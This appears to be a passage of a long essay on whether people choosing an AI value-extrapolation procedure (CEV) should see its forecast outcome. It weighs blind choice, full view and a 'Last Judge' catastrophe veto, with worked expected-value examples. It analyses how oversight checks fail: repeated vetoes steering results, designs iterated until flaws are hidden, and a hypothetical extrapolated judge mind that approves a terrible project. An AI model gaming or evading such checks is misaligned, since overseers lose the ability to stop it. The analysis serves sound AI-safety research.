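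Information can also hurt a whole group, even if every member is rational. Suppose two equally strong factions can either accept a procedure or fight. The procedure is equally likely to vindicate either side, and is worth 10 to the winner and 0 to the loser. Fighting is worth 2 to each. Before anyone sees a forecast, each faction expects 5 from the procedure and accepts it. If both learn who will win, the side that would lose fights instead, and both get 2. The winner could offer the loser a share of the gains to keep the peace, but a moral victory is hard to divide.

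Rawls considers the objection that his veil of ignorance is irrational because people should choose principles using all the knowledge available. His answer is mostly about how groups reach agreement. People who don't know their own position have nothing to bargain with. With full information, he thinks, they could agree unanimously on only a few obvious cases. Good's theorem doesn't contradict this, because it concerns one person who doesn't need anybody's consent.

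The theorem also requires precise beliefs and desires, which few people have about moral reflection. According to *Can free evidence be bad?*, the result does not extend to people with imprecise beliefs or desires, given the plausible existing theories of how such people should decide. This is puzzling because it seems irrational to pay to avoid free evidence, but rational to have imprecise beliefs.

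For example, suppose a bet pays 3 if a fair coin lands heads and costs 1 if it lands tails. It is worth 1 on average, so a cautious woman is happy to take it. Before she does, a truthful friend offers to tell her whether the statements "the coin landed heads" and "insects feel pain" match, meaning that both are true or both are false. She thinks any probability from 0 to 1 that insects feel pain is defensible. If the friend says the statements match, the probability of heads becomes the same as the probability that insects feel pain, so it could be anything. It could also be anything if they don't match. If her policy is to refuse any bet that might be a bad one, she will refuse this one whichever answer she hears. She knows this beforehand, so she has a reason to ask her friend not to tell her.

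Something similar could happen with an outcome forecast. A chooser might have good reasons to trust a careful procedure, and then learn that it ends by giving insects legal rights. That may be a great moral advance if insects feel pain, or a serious mistake if they don't, so the forecast could easily leave her less sure what to do. This doesn't mean she should refuse to look, because a forecast of mass torture would still clearly count against a procedure. But she can't appeal to Good's theorem to show that looking always helps.

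### Letting a result count against a procedure

Rawls is the best-known advocate of choosing in ignorance, but he considered the results when he designed the conditions of the choice, which he calls the original position. He describes working on it "from both ends". He starts with conditions that most people would accept, such as that nobody should be able to tailor principles to their own case. He then works out which principles people would choose under them, and compares those principles with the moral judgements he is most confident about. He treats the injustice of religious intolerance and racial discrimination as provisional fixed points that any theory has to fit. If the principles conflict with such judgements, he can change either the judgements or the original position, and he goes back and forth until the principles and judgements agree. He calls the final state reflective equilibrium.

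Rawls reports one case where the original design failed. The people behind the veil know that they are all alive at the same time, although they don't know when. They could therefore agree that nobody has a duty to save for later generations. They would lose nothing by this, because their decision can't change whether earlier generations saved. Rawls doesn't accept this as the result of a fair procedure. He changes his assumptions about what motivates the people behind the veil, and requires them to choose principles they would want all earlier generations to have followed.

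Rawls also writes that "we want to define the original position so that we get the desired solution." In context, he means a solution that isn't distorted by the parties' bargaining power, though the sentence sounds like an admission of rigging when quoted alone. The savings case fits this description, because the living were using the one fact they knew about themselves to favour their own generation, and Rawls was correcting for a gap in the veil of ignorance.

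A defender of blind choice can add that the people in Rawls's story never see the results. Only Rawls does, and he designs the conditions of the choice without taking part in it. An AI project could divide the work the same way, with one group testing designs and another choosing among them blind. But Rawls was writing a book, so if he had quietly adjusted his theory to suit himself, readers could have disagreed with it, and many did. The people who adjust a reflection procedure until it gives the desired solution may be able to put that solution into effect, and they have their own religion and politics. The further they go beyond closing holes in the veil, the more it looks like they are choosing the result they want.

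The same back-and-forth can apply to a person's own reflection. Suppose a father believes that ten years of study would improve his values, and then learns from a reliable forecast that he would end up caring no more about his daughter than about a stranger. He could decide that his love for her is a mistake, or that something is wrong with the ten years of study. His future self would disagree with the second conclusion, but that proves little, because a man brainwashed into caring only about paperclips would also be glad of the brainwashing. Almost any process that changes people's values can leave them pleased with the change. If their later approval can't show that a process is sound, they have to judge it partly by what they care about now.

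This is a persuasive argument for looking, but a slaveholder in 1800 could have used it too. He might have learned that ten years of study would turn him into an abolitionist, and concluded that the books were flawed. Rawls partly answers this objection by limiting his fixed points to judgements that people have examined carefully and that too much attention to their own interests is unlikely to have distorted. The slaveholder's belief that he may own people fails that test badly, but the father's special concern for his daughter may not pass it easily either.

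The father could instead investigate how he would come to change his mind. He could ask whether the reading list includes the best arguments on each side, whether the course would isolate him from his family, and whether anyone would pressure him to agree. He can learn all this without learning what he would conclude, so a supporter of blind choice would approve. If nothing looks wrong but he would still become indifferent to his daughter, only a forecast of that outcome could warn him. How much such a forecast should reduce his trust in the course depends on how often sound procedures lead to conclusions that look wrong beforehand.

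Rawls offers a further argument against second thoughts. Once people have reasoned from their principles to a conclusion, and properly weighed their own interests along the way, they can't count those interests again because they dislike the result. That seems right for a minister who lost on the reactors. It applies less well to a result that nobody imagined when weighing their interests, because the interests it affects haven't yet been counted. Yudkowsky goes further, holding that fairness doesn't oblige the people who build the machine to run it if their extrapolated selves would regret having built it.

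### Hearing from the people affected

Jürgen Habermas (1929–2026), a German philosopher and social theorist, objected to the veil for a different reason. He thought impartiality should come from people learning how a rule looks from one another's positions, and the veil removes the differences they would learn about. Rawls agrees that the veil has this effect and welcomes it. Since everyone behind the veil is equally rational and similarly situated, the same arguments convince them all, and he says we can regard their agreement as the choice of one person selected at random.

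Kędziora (2019), in *Habermas and Rawls on an Epistemic Status of the Principles of Justice*, describes Habermas's test for moral norms. A norm is valid if everyone concerned could freely accept the foreseeable consequences and side effects that its general observance would have for each person's interests and values. Participants can't apply this test without knowing the consequences. By analogy, people choosing a reflection procedure would have to know its outcome and hear from those who would live with the result.

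Suppose a committee of hearing people learns that a procedure would lead society to cure all deafness at birth. They might see nothing to worry about until deaf people pointed out that this would end their languages and the communities that use them. The committee might still favour the cure, but it would understand much better what it was choosing. Nobody could have raised the point if the forecast had been kept secret.

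A supporter of blind choice could reply that deaf people should make their case during the reflection itself. If the procedure lets them take part properly, it will take their languages into account before it reaches any conclusion. If it doesn't, deaf people can point out that design flaw without a forecast of the outcome. This reply works well for groups who exist now and know they have something at stake, but it does little for future people or for those who don't yet realise that a procedure will affect them.

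Open discussion of known outcomes also gives more power to people who are already powerful. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this problem in the work of John Locke, who imagined free and equal people founding a government while knowing everything about themselves. Most of them could rationally agree to give up their political rights in return for the benefits of political society, and the result could be a state where only a small class of propertied white men may vote or hold office. Rawls blamed this on the parties' knowledge, which allowed the rich and powerful to use their position to extract better terms.

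Habermas would not count a coerced deal as valid, but a real discussion about humanity's future is unlikely to be free of coercion. A government that controlled a powerful AI could hear everyone out and then use that control to pressure them into accepting its terms. Whether it is safer to choose a procedure knowing its outcome or blind to it would then depend on whether the weaker parties could use the information to do more than object.

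### An impartial choice with a bad result

The economist John Roemer doubts that a veil of ignorance leads to justice. In the version proposed by the economist John Harsanyi, someone chooses how society should distribute resources without knowing which member they will be. In *Egalitarianism against the Veil of Ignorance*, Roemer (2001) added an axiom and more information about the people concerned to Harsanyi's argument, so that it yields a single way of ranking distributions. Under that ranking, society should transfer resources from disabled people to able ones.

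For example, two people might share 10 units of resources. The able person gets 2√*x* units of welfare from *x* units of resources, and the disabled person gets only √*x*, perhaps because much of their share goes on equipment and care. A chooser who has an equal chance of being either person and wants to maximize expected welfare should give 8 units to the able person and 2 to the disabled one.

| Division of resources (able, disabled) | Able person's welfare | Disabled person's welfare | Chooser's average |
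|---|---|---|---|
| 5 and 5 | 4.47 | 2.24 | 3.35 |
| 8 and 2 | 5.66 | 1.41 | 3.54 |

The chooser followed the rules, didn't know which person they would be, and put resources where they would produce the most welfare. Most people would still think it unjust to take three of the disabled person's five units and give them to someone already better off. They might not have suspected a problem until they saw the table.

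The usual defence is that Harsanyi and Rawls use different veils. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls Harsanyi's veil thin, because his chooser knows everyone's desires and circumstances but not which person they are. Rawls's veil is thick, because it also hides everyone's particular desires and the state of their society. Rawls argues that people behind it would first secure basic liberties and then make the worst-off as well off as possible. He has a reason for the thick veil that doesn't depend on liking its results. People in a racist society may have racist desires, and a chooser who tried to satisfy everyone's existing desires would build the racism into the rules.

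That defence doesn't work for every version of the veil. In *The Veil of Ignorance Violates Priority*, Moreno-Ternero and Roemer (2008) modelled Ronald Dworkin's version formally and found that it also conflicts with the view that less able people should have priority in the distribution of wealth. A committed utilitarian might not want a defence anyway, and could accept Roemer's result as what justice requires.

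Roemer's result also supports full view less than it first appears to. He derived it from the rules, without a forecast, and a blind chooser may do the same. Harsanyi's chooser, meanwhile, can see that the disabled person will get 2 units out of 10, and approves because this division raises the chooser's own expected welfare. Critics object because they judge the division by a different standard, such as what society owes to disabled people. Someone who looked at the forecast of a reflection procedure would also need their own standard, because if they had already decided that whatever the procedure concludes must be right, they would approve of any outcome.

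## The case for seeing only whether the outcome is catastrophic

A *catastrophe screen* is a form of partial blinding in which the chooser consults the forecast only to find out whether a procedure would end in catastrophe. She would learn that one procedure leads to mass torture, but not whether any of the others favours Christians, vegetarians or her own party.

Yudkowsky's wiki page on CEV reaches the idea of checking only for catastrophe through a conflict between debugging and what he calls moral hazard, the temptation for programmers to take control of the future. Programmers who look at CEV's output can use it to train the system better, or at least check that nothing has gone horribly wrong. But they may also want to override a result they dislike, which would defeat the purpose of building CEV. In his example, ancient Greeks who look at the output are horrified by a future without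 glorious deaths in combat, while those who refuse to look are turned into paperclips.

The two groups needed different information, though. The Greeks only had to know that everybody would die to prevent the paperclips, but they had to know how people in the future would live to object to the missing battles. A warning limited to mass death would have saved them from the paperclips without giving them a reason to interfere with the peace.

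### The Last Judge

Yudkowsky's Last Judge could give this warning. In 2004 he described someone "chosen for their tolerance and broad-mindedness" who would return a single 1 or 0. On the wiki page, 1 means proceed and 0 means stop, and the programmers learn nothing more after a 0. He imagines the judge, a volunteer, in a room with explosives that go off if the answer is 0. This would stop the judge from explaining the decision, but it would also give a judge who wanted to live a strong reason to answer 1.

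In the 2004 essay, Yudkowsky defends the judge this way: "Steering wheels are forbidden; off switches are not." He thinks programmers who adjust a running CEV are taking over the world. But he also thinks they have no duty to run a machine they want no part in, so they can shut it down, vote on shutting it down, or leave that decision to a Last Judge. Until they set the AI irrevocably in motion, he writes, anyone can say no and humanity will be no worse off than before. That is too optimistic if a rival is about to switch on something worse, or if people are dying of diseases that a working CEV would have cured. Still, a judge who can only stop the AI has far less power than one who can change it.

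Yudkowsky also considered making CEV itself more sensitive to "no" than to "yes". Suppose there is an 80% chance that our distant future selves will value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't understand. He thinks this might be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but a good reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes that already exist. By the end of the essay he had doubts about building such rules into the starting process, because they might make it too hard to change. The reasoning still supports a Last Judge, because forbidding one future rules out far less than insisting on one.

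He was not certain a judge would be necessary. His general safety rule was to trust nothing until he had seen it work better than he did, and he expected a more developed theory of AI to settle what checks this required. He also warned that a Last Judge would be hard to set up safely.

### How repeated vetoes become steering

Someone who uses an off switch often enough can steer the outcome with it. Yudkowsky measures this danger in bits. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question that halves the possibilities, so picking one of *N* equally likely results takes log₂ *N* bits. The three tries he would allow therefore give the programmers log₂ 3, or about 1.6, bits of influence over the future. Sixteen tries, which he thinks they should be extremely reluctant to make, would give them 4 bits.

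Suppose a judge wants the world to stop eating meat, and dishonestly calls any result other than a worldwide ban a catastrophe. Each new design has an independent 25% chance of ending with a ban. If the project shuts down for good after one rejection, the judge can prevent other results but can't raise the chance of a ban above 25%. If the programmers instead make a new design after each rejection, the chance that at least one of *N* tries leads to a ban is 1 − 0.75ᴺ.

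| Tries allowed | Maximum influence | Chance of a result that each try produces 25% of the time | Chance of a result that each try produces 0.1% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 bits | 25% | 0.1% |
| 3 | 1.6 bits | 58% | 0.3% |
| 16 | 4 bits | 99% | 1.6% |

With *N* tries, a judge can multiply the chance of any particular result by at most *N*. Three tries would hardly help someone with a very unusual vision of the future, but they would more than double the chance of a meat ban. The judge can do this without touching the design, by rejecting results as long as other people keep building new procedures.

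The programmers can steer the outcome too, because they decide what to try next if the first version of CEV fails. Yudkowsky would then consider extrapolating an idealised generic human, the same human with a push towards altruism, or an imaginary civilisation of people in the top 1% for niceness. Programmers disagree about what niceness is, so anyone who picks from this list is partly picking whose idea of it will prevail.

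Repeated attempts also make the check less reliable. In a footnote to his wiki page, Yudkowsky says that if a project needed a dozen tries, the one that finally passed would probably be the first whose remaining flaws were all hidden. The programmers would have searched for a design in which the judge saw no flaws, which is easier to find than a design that has none.

Even a veto that nobody uses can influence a design. Members of Congress often rewrite a bill because they expect the president to veto it, and programmers who knew their judge's opinions might change their design for the same reason. The organisers could reduce this effect by choosing the judge by lottery after the programmers have finished.

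### What a chooser can safely know

The British moral philosophers R. M. Hare and Derek Parfit argued that impartiality doesn't require a veil of ignorance as thick as Rawls's. They thought it was enough to hide the facts that let choosers favour themselves. Behind this thinner veil, people could know exactly how many rich and poor their society contains, as long as each of them assumed an equal chance of being anyone.

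Harsanyi's thin veil favours the highest average welfare and Rawls's thick one favours the worst-off, so critics have suspected Rawls of choosing his veil for its results. The dispute continues. In *Avoiding risks behind the veil of ignorance*, Weithman argues against the philosopher Lara Buchak that the equal-chance assumption is untenable.

A thin veil is appealing for a reflection procedure because it would hide only who had won, but it is hard to apply to a moral outcome, which shows whose opinions prevailed. With incomes, an official can study a table of what everybody will earn without knowing which row is hers. But if a forecast describes a world without animal farming, every vegetarian who reads it will know that their side won. An editor could delete all such clues, but the thin veil would then be much like a catastrophe screen, because most of what remained would be facts that nearly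 everyone judges the same way, such as whether people are alive and whether anyone is torturing them.

### Which outcomes count as catastrophes

The political philosopher David Estlund's list of disasters could serve as a starting point, though he meant it for judging governments. *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority* (Estlund 2009) argues that fairness alone can't explain why people should obey democratic laws, since tossing a coin would be just as fair. A democracy must also tend to make better decisions than the coin. To assess this without first agreeing on what justice is, Estlund suggests looking at how well governments avoid six "primary bads": war, famine, economic collapse, political collapse, epidemic and genocide. He doesn't count justified wars, such as those fought in self-defence.

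He wants a short and varied list of very serious evils that all reasonable people could accept as evils. He leaves out the damnation of souls because many reasonable people don't believe in it, even though it may be worse than anything on the list if some Christians are right. An objection that depends on one race's right to rule another is not reasonable and carries no weight, but a view can be mistaken and still be reasonable.

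The list would also help a Last Judge justify a veto. Estlund denies that knowing best gives someone the right to rule: "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A judge who stops an AI because it would cause a famine can give a reason that almost everybody accepts, whereas one who stops it because of superior moral insight has no good answer to Estlund's question.

But a list on which everybody agrees can miss terrible outcomes. The world of the "selfish bastards" could be peaceful, rich and stable while its citizens tortured artificial people for fun, and it would pass all six tests. A prosperous society that kept slaves might pass too. Estlund calls racial apartheid a disaster but leaves it off the list, because a government's record on genocide may be enough to judge how it would handle other injustices. That makes sense when a few examples represent thousands of decisions, but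 a screen has to catch whatever is wrong with one particular outcome.

Someone could add a seventh item, such as suffering inflicted on a vast scale without consent, but they would then have to decide whose suffering counts. If animals count, the present world arguably fails the screen because of its farms. If artificial minds don't count, the "selfish bastards" pass it. Either way, whoever writes the list takes a position on a moral question that the reflection procedure was supposed to settle. The most serious objection to a catastrophe screen is that taking such a position brings back the partiality that blindness was meant to remove.

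One reply is that people can write the list of forbidden outcomes before anyone makes a forecast. Their opinions would still influence it, but they couldn't add an item just to block a result they had seen. Choosing blind also involves moral choices. Yudkowsky, who wants the programmers to leave as much as possible to humanity, admits that "the decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision." And a short list of forbidden outcomes leaves far more open than a list of goals would. These replies are fairly convincing about famine and genocide, but much weaker for animals and artificial minds, where writing the list early would only lock in the mistakes of the people who wrote it.

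Yudkowsky refused to write a bill of rights into CEV, and he would also object to putting the list inside the procedure. He thought the most anyone could do was appoint a Last Judge with an off switch, since "predetermining the outcome makes it a farce." A more recent paper, *Position* (2026), instead proposes a floor of accuracy, honesty, competence and predictable rules that even humanity's extrapolated wishes could not override. If idealised humans endorsed a well-meant deception, CEV would deceive people, but an AI with the floor would not.

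*Position* defends the floor as a set of means that almost any goals require, like Rawls's primary goods, rather than as a view about which goals are best. This defence works well for accuracy and competence, because an AI must reason well to work out what people would want if they knew more. It is less secure for honesty, which *Position* admits might not survive extrapolation. The floor would also do little to stop the "selfish bastards", who could torture artificial people competently, openly and according to published rules. But unlike a catastrophe screen, the floor lets the AI keep working within limits when it would otherwise be shut down.

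People who agree on the list must still decide how bad an outcome has to be to count as catastrophic. The libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick faced a similar problem in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*. He treats rights as side constraints, which limit what anyone may do to a person even for a good purpose, but leaves open whether someone may violate them to avert a "catastrophic moral horror". Supporters of a screen likewise want a rule against judging a procedure by its results, with an exception for the worst ones. A critic might ask why the torture of a million people should trigger the exception if the torture of a thousand doesn't.

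Any exact threshold for catastrophe will be somewhat arbitrary, but so is the voting age, and few people think that newborns should vote or that nobody should. *Side constraints, Lockean individual rights, and the moral basis of libertarianism* (2011) criticises Nozick for moving from the claim that something holds "to some extent" to the claim that it holds "entirely". A defender of complete blindness can make the same mistake by arguing that, because the danger of partiality is a good reason to ignore many outcomes, we should ignore even extermination.

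### Who judges, and what happens next

A single judge may be eccentric, frightened or corrupt. A panel drawn from every large religion and political camp would be safer, particularly if it could stop a procedure only by unanimous vote. It would then be unlikely to veto an outcome that merely disappointed some members, because the winning side would have to call its own victory a catastrophe. But one member who agreed with the "selfish bastards" could also protect them from a veto.

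Yudkowsky's wiki page deals with that case by giving the veto to idealised versions of the people who built the AI, in three stages.

1. The AI works out what everyone on Earth would want after extrapolation, as if nobody were going to check the answer.
2. It then extrapolates the wishes of the project's contributors, giving more weight to those who contributed more. They can accept or reject the whole result, but they can't correct it. If they accept it, the AI carries it out.
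3. If they reject it, the AI extrapolates everyone again, leaving out whatever in them would ignore other people's wishes and welfare if it had unchecked power. The contributors vote on this fallback too. If they reject it as well, the AI shuts down safely.

Yudkowsky thinks the people left out at the third stage could hardly complain, because if it is acceptable to act without regard for others, the contributors may disregard them.

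He specifies the fallback in advance, so nobody redesigns anything after a rejection. The process can end in only three ways, which limits the contributors to at most 1.6 bits of influence, the same as programmers with three tries. They could still gain more by writing a fallback that suited them, which is a reason to choose the fallback blind too.

The proposal on the wiki page is also designed to prevent strategic voting. People who expected a check might adjust their wishes to get past it, so the AI removes their concern about the check when it extrapolates their wishes. It also stops the contributors from considering whether the fallback might suit them better. They must decide whether the result is "too horrible to be allowed", even if they would prefer a different one. A living judge could not forget the alternatives on request, but organisers could avoid telling the judge what would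 follow a rejection.

Judges also need something to inspect. *Superintelligence 15*, part of a reading guide to Nick Bostrom's book on advanced AI, mentions a preview function, in which an AI would describe its planned actions before taking them. A short description might leave out what makes the outcome horrific, and a long one might influence the judge in other ways. The judge would also have to decide how much weight to give the reasons behind an outcome.

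In his 2004 essay, Yudkowsky describes an AI that follows each individual's wishes separately. A six-month-old baby has no wish to grow into an ordinary adult, so the AI might turn it into a very intelligent infant. Yudkowsky invites the reader to act as Last Judge, look at the "weeping and bereft parents", read the wise philosophical justifications, and decide whether to shut down the AI. The judge might reject a real improvement without seeing the justifications, but might be persuaded to accept anything after reading them. Yudkowsky expected to get some such questions wrong, and it is far from clear that anyone alive could reliably distinguish a horrifying outcome from an improvement.

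Even a single bit can reveal more than the organisers intended. If everyone knows that the judge considers universal atheism a catastrophe, for example, they can infer from a 1 that religion will survive. Rivals who had agreed not to care about the result might then start fighting over it. People learn very little from a 1 about who has won if the judge stops only outcomes that every camp would call catastrophic, so a narrow definition of catastrophe helps to prevent such fights as well as limiting the judge's power.

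After a 0, the programmers have the opposite problem of knowing too little. The cause might be a bug, a cruel minority or a squeamish judge. The Greeks would know not to switch on their machine, but not how to repair it. The organisers could let the judge give a third answer if the machine is not carrying out its design. The programmers would then know where to look, without learning which opinions had won. Each further answer would make repairs easier, but would also give a dishonest judge more ways to guide the next attempt.

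### Why a Last Judge may not be enough

Thomas Cederborg, who found the flaw in the lottery version of CEV, thinks people could rely on the judge too much. In *The proposal to add a "Last Judge" to an AI*, he accepts that a judge might be useful, but denies that having one makes it less urgent to work out what an AI should aim at. The off switch might not work. Reckless people might remove it because they were sure their goal was right. Sensible people might also disable it. If the judge kept rejecting designs while a rival prepared to launch something known to be terrible, they could reasonably suspect a fault in the judge and go ahead.

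He spends longer on a version in which the switch belongs to an extrapolated person, as in Yudkowsky's three-stage process. Suppose the designers try to extrapolate a man called Steve but have misunderstood what a human mind is. They produce a very intelligent mind based on the details of Steve's neurons, but it isn't a version of Steve. It understands the designers' mistake perfectly, but because it did not come from a human being, it feels deeply uncomfortable about vetoing a human project, so it approves a terrible one. Steve can't see what is wrong with the project, or he wouldn't have joined it, and the AI is pursuing exactly the goal its designers specified.

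The details are fanciful, but the general worry is sound. If the designers use the same mistaken idea to build both the procedure and the judge, the check may fail exactly when they need it. Cederborg points out that one possible safeguard, requiring the extrapolated judge to approve of the method that produced it, could favour minds unable to see what is wrong with that method.

An ordinary human judge would avoid some of this trouble. Steve can't find the flaw by thinking about the AI's goal, but he might notice it at once if he saw a forecast of a world ruled by hateful fanatics. This is the main advantage of looking at outcomes, but it only helps with horrors that an unimproved human can recognise. Such a judge might misunderstand a much stranger future.

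Cederborg also argues that a judge could make things worse, and compares this with a car's brakes. By preventing crashes, brakes may allow a driver to reach a place where something far worse happens. A judge might likewise catch the bugs that would have ruined a project early on, and so let the programmers build exactly what they intended. If their goal contained a flaw that the judge couldn't see, ordinary people might have been better off with the bugs. Cederborg still thinks a sensible driver is usually safer with brakes, and that a seatbelt is dangerous only to someone who believes it makes crashes harmless.

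A project could have both a judge and people who study its goals beforehand. *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* argues that this study should begin now, because even shutting down every competing AI project might not leave much time for it later. Such study can also reduce the danger without finding a good goal, since showing that a popular proposal is bad may be enough to stop people from using it. In the lottery version of CEV, a Last Judge who saw the cruel 1% in control could only have answered 0, while Cederborg, by studying the proposal, could tell the programmers which rule to change.

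## A worked comparison of the three positions

Supporters of blind choice mostly worry about partiality, and supporters of full view mostly worry about catastrophe. Comparing the two worries requires numbers, so the example below uses invented ones. They were chosen to keep the arithmetic simple and are not estimates.

Suppose a chooser must adopt one of two reflection procedures whose designs look equally good. Each has an independent 5% chance of ending in catastrophe, a 47.5% chance of a balanced outcome and a 47.5% chance of a tilted one. A catastrophe is worth −100 to everyone together, and the chooser would hate it as much as anybody. A balanced outcome is worth 10 to everyone together. A tilted outcome, which favours the chooser's religion, party or moral opinions, is worth only 4, but she prefers it.

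### Four ways to choose

A chooser who can't see the outcomes might as well toss a coin. The expected value of a blind choice is

0.475 × 10 + 0.475 × 4 − 0.05 × 100 = 1.65.

A self-favouring chooser with full view takes a tilted outcome whenever at least one procedure offers it, which happens 1 − 0.525², or about 72.4%, of the time. Both procedures end in catastrophe 0.05², or 0.25%, of the time. In the remaining 27.3% of cases, she settles for a balanced outcome. The expected value is

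0.7244 × 4 + 0.2731 × 10 − 0.0025 × 100 = 5.38.

A perfect catastrophe screen tells her only which procedures would be catastrophic. Unless both are, she gets an acceptable outcome, worth 7 on average:

0.9975 × 7 − 0.0025 × 100 = 6.73.

An impartial chooser with full view takes a balanced outcome whenever she can:

0.7244 × 10 + 0.2731 × 4 − 0.0025 × 100 = 8.09.

The impartial chooser does best, as Good's theorem implies. But if nobody can be sure that the chooser is impartial, the screen is safer. It avoids the same catastrophes as full view and withholds only the information a partial chooser would misuse.

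The self-favouring chooser's large advantage over the blind one is more surprising. Let *p* be each procedure's risk of catastrophe. A warning helps when exactly one procedure is catastrophic, which happens with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*). In that case, a blind chooser picks the catastrophic one half the time and loses 107, the difference between 7 and −100. The warning is therefore worth 107*p*(1 − *p*), or 5.08 when the risk is 5%.

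Partiality does harm only when both procedures are safe and exactly one is tilted, which has a probability of (1 − *p*)²/2. The self-favouring chooser then always takes the tilted outcome, while a blind chooser takes it half the time. The difference costs the public 3 on average, so partiality costs 1.5(1 − *p*)² overall, or 1.35 when the risk is 5%. Blind choice is better than self-favouring full view only if

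1.5(1 − *p*)² > 107*p*(1 − *p*),

which means that *p* must be below 1.5/108.5, or about 1.4%.

This threshold depends heavily on how bad a catastrophe is. Blind choice is better when the risk is below 5.3% if a catastrophe is worth −20, but only when it is below 0.15% if a catastrophe is worth −1,000. Making the chooser's partiality more harmful has less effect. With the risk at 5% and a catastrophe at −100, a tilted outcome would have to be worth about −11 for blind choice to be better, and many people would call that outcome a disaster too.

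A longer list of procedures strengthens the case for choosing blind. With sixteen to choose from, a self-favouring chooser almost always finds a tilted outcome, so the value of full view falls from 5.38 to 4.00. Blind choice is still worth 1.65, and it now wins at any risk of catastrophe below about 2.8%. Yudkowsky warned about this gerrymandering, but even here it does less harm than a 5% risk of catastrophe.

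### When the screen makes mistakes

No real screen would be perfect. It could pass a catastrophic outcome (a *miss*) or reject an acceptable one (a *false alarm*). Suppose it misses half of catastrophes and rejects 30% of acceptable outcomes, whether balanced or tilted. If both procedures pass or both fail, the chooser picks between them at random.

Each procedure now passes with probability 0.95 × 0.7 + 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.69. One that passes is worth 3.123 on average, and one that fails is worth −1.629. At least one passes 1 − 0.31², or 90.39%, of the time, so the screen's value is

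0.9039 × 3.123 − 0.0961 × 1.629 = 2.67.

That is 1.02 more than blind choice, or a fifth of what the perfect screen gained. In this example, the share of the perfect gain that a screen keeps is one minus its miss rate minus its false alarm rate, here 1 − 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2. A screen with miss and false alarm rates of 10% each would keep 80%. A judge who rejected everything would never miss a catastrophe, but would have a false alarm rate of 100% and so be no use in choosing between the procedures.

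The rule assumes that false alarms fall evenly on balanced and tilted outcomes. A judge who shared the chooser's opinions might reject 60% of balanced outcomes and no tilted ones. The overall false alarm rate would still be 30%, so anyone who audited the judge's total number of errors would find nothing unusual. But the screen would be worth only 1.81, barely more than choosing blind.

Someone who reads the whole forecast may also misjudge it, so a fair comparison with this faulty screen assumes that she makes the same errors. Suppose that a catastrophe she fails to recognise is equally likely to look balanced or tilted, and that she picks at random if both outcomes look catastrophic to her. The last column of the table shows the result.

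| Way of choosing | Value if nobody misjudges an outcome | Value with 50% misses and 30% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Blind choice | 1.65 | 1.65 |
| Full view, self-favouring chooser | 5.38 | 1.98 |
| Catastrophe screen | 6.73 | 2.67 |
| Full view, impartial chooser | 8.09 | 3.35 |

The ranking stays the same, but the self-favouring chooser is now only 0.33 ahead of the blind one, and blind choice does better at any risk below 3.4%. The strongest case for choosing blind may therefore be that present judges are bad at recognising catastrophes, not that they are unusually selfish.

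### What the example leaves out

The example has one chooser, who doesn't need anyone else's agreement. If publishing a full forecast had a 3.5% chance of starting a conflict as bad as a catastrophe, that would cancel the advantage of self-favouring full view over blind choice. The chance would have to be 4.8% to cancel the perfect screen's advantage. The screen also reveals less for people to fight about.

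Legitimacy is harder to put into numbers. A balanced outcome may be worth less than 10 if half the population believes someone rigged the choice, and a tilted one may be worth more than 4 if the losers accept it as fair. Someone who thinks moral reflection is like Rawls's fair gamble would reject the example altogether, because it gives each outcome a value that doesn't depend on how people reached it.

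The example also assumes the chooser dreads every catastrophe. Some people would welcome a future in which their own side enslaved everyone else, even if its total value were −100. Suppose the chooser would welcome half of the possible catastrophes and prefer them to anything else on offer. She would then use her full view to seek them out, and the value of full view would fall from 5.38 to 0.30. Blind choice does better than full view once she would welcome more than about 37% of catastrophes. A screen would still help, provided somebody else operated it.

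The comparison also makes the convenient assumption that the two procedures' risks are independent. If the same hidden flaw would ruin both, a warning about it can't help anyone choose between them. With a 5% chance that both fail together, even a perfect screen is worth only 1.65 to someone who has to pick one, but it is worth 6.65 to someone who can refuse both and keep a world worth 0. Rival procedures designed by the same people, with the same ideas about human minds, could easily share a flaw, so being able to refuse both may matter more than being able to compare them.

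Finally, the blind chooser in the example cannot favour herself, but a real one might be able to. *Treatment Effect Bias from Sample Snooping* (2020) shows, with theory and simulations, that self-interested statisticians who can't see their outcome data may produce about as much bias as those who can.

### Information lost and motivation lost

Vermeule found the same trade-off between information and neutrality in the American Constitution. A regulator who used to work in an industry has friends there but understands it better than a judge who has none. If every new law took effect ten years after it passed, legislators would be unsure whom it would benefit, but the laws in force would never reflect anything learned in the past decade.

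The trade-off may explain why the Constitution's ban on retroactive laws covers crimes but not most civil matters. Legislators who punish past acts know who will suffer, and Vermeule thinks criminal penalties do cruder and more frightening harm than civil ones. Keeping legislators from knowing who will suffer is therefore worth the loss of flexibility in criminal law, but often not in civil law.

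Vermeule distrusts this kind of explanation, though, and calls the idea "too powerful to be really useful". People can always defend a veil by supposing that the hidden information was worth little, or oppose it by supposing the opposite. Unless they estimate the information's value, they can justify any arrangement. The invented example has the same weakness, because two people who accept its arithmetic can still reach opposite conclusions by assuming different risks of catastrophe. At a 5% risk, self-favouring full view is better than blind choice by 5.38 to 1.65, but at a 1% risk, blind choice is better by 5.93 to 5.52.

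Researchers have estimated how much withholding information worsens decisions in some ordinary settings. Uchida (2025), in *What Do Blind Evaluations Reveal?*, had 245 reviewers judge 657 submissions to a neuroscience conference. Two reviewers of each submission saw the authors' names and two didn't. Five years later, the papers that blind review would have accepted were about as good as those that ordinary review would have accepted. Uchida could rule out an average difference of more than about five citations, or a tenth of a standard deviation, so hiding the names seems to have reduced the quality of accepted papers little or not at all.

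Reviewers may not have been getting much information in the first place. *Blinded versus Unblinded Review*, a similar experiment by Timothy Pleskac and colleagues, covered 530 conference submissions. Only 40% of the top-rated submissions were the same with and without names. In *Does Hiding Author Names Make Science Fairer?* (2025), a summary from the study's publisher, INFORMS, Pleskac says he was most surprised by how much reviewers differed from one another, whether or not they saw the names. Neither system strongly predicted which papers would succeed.

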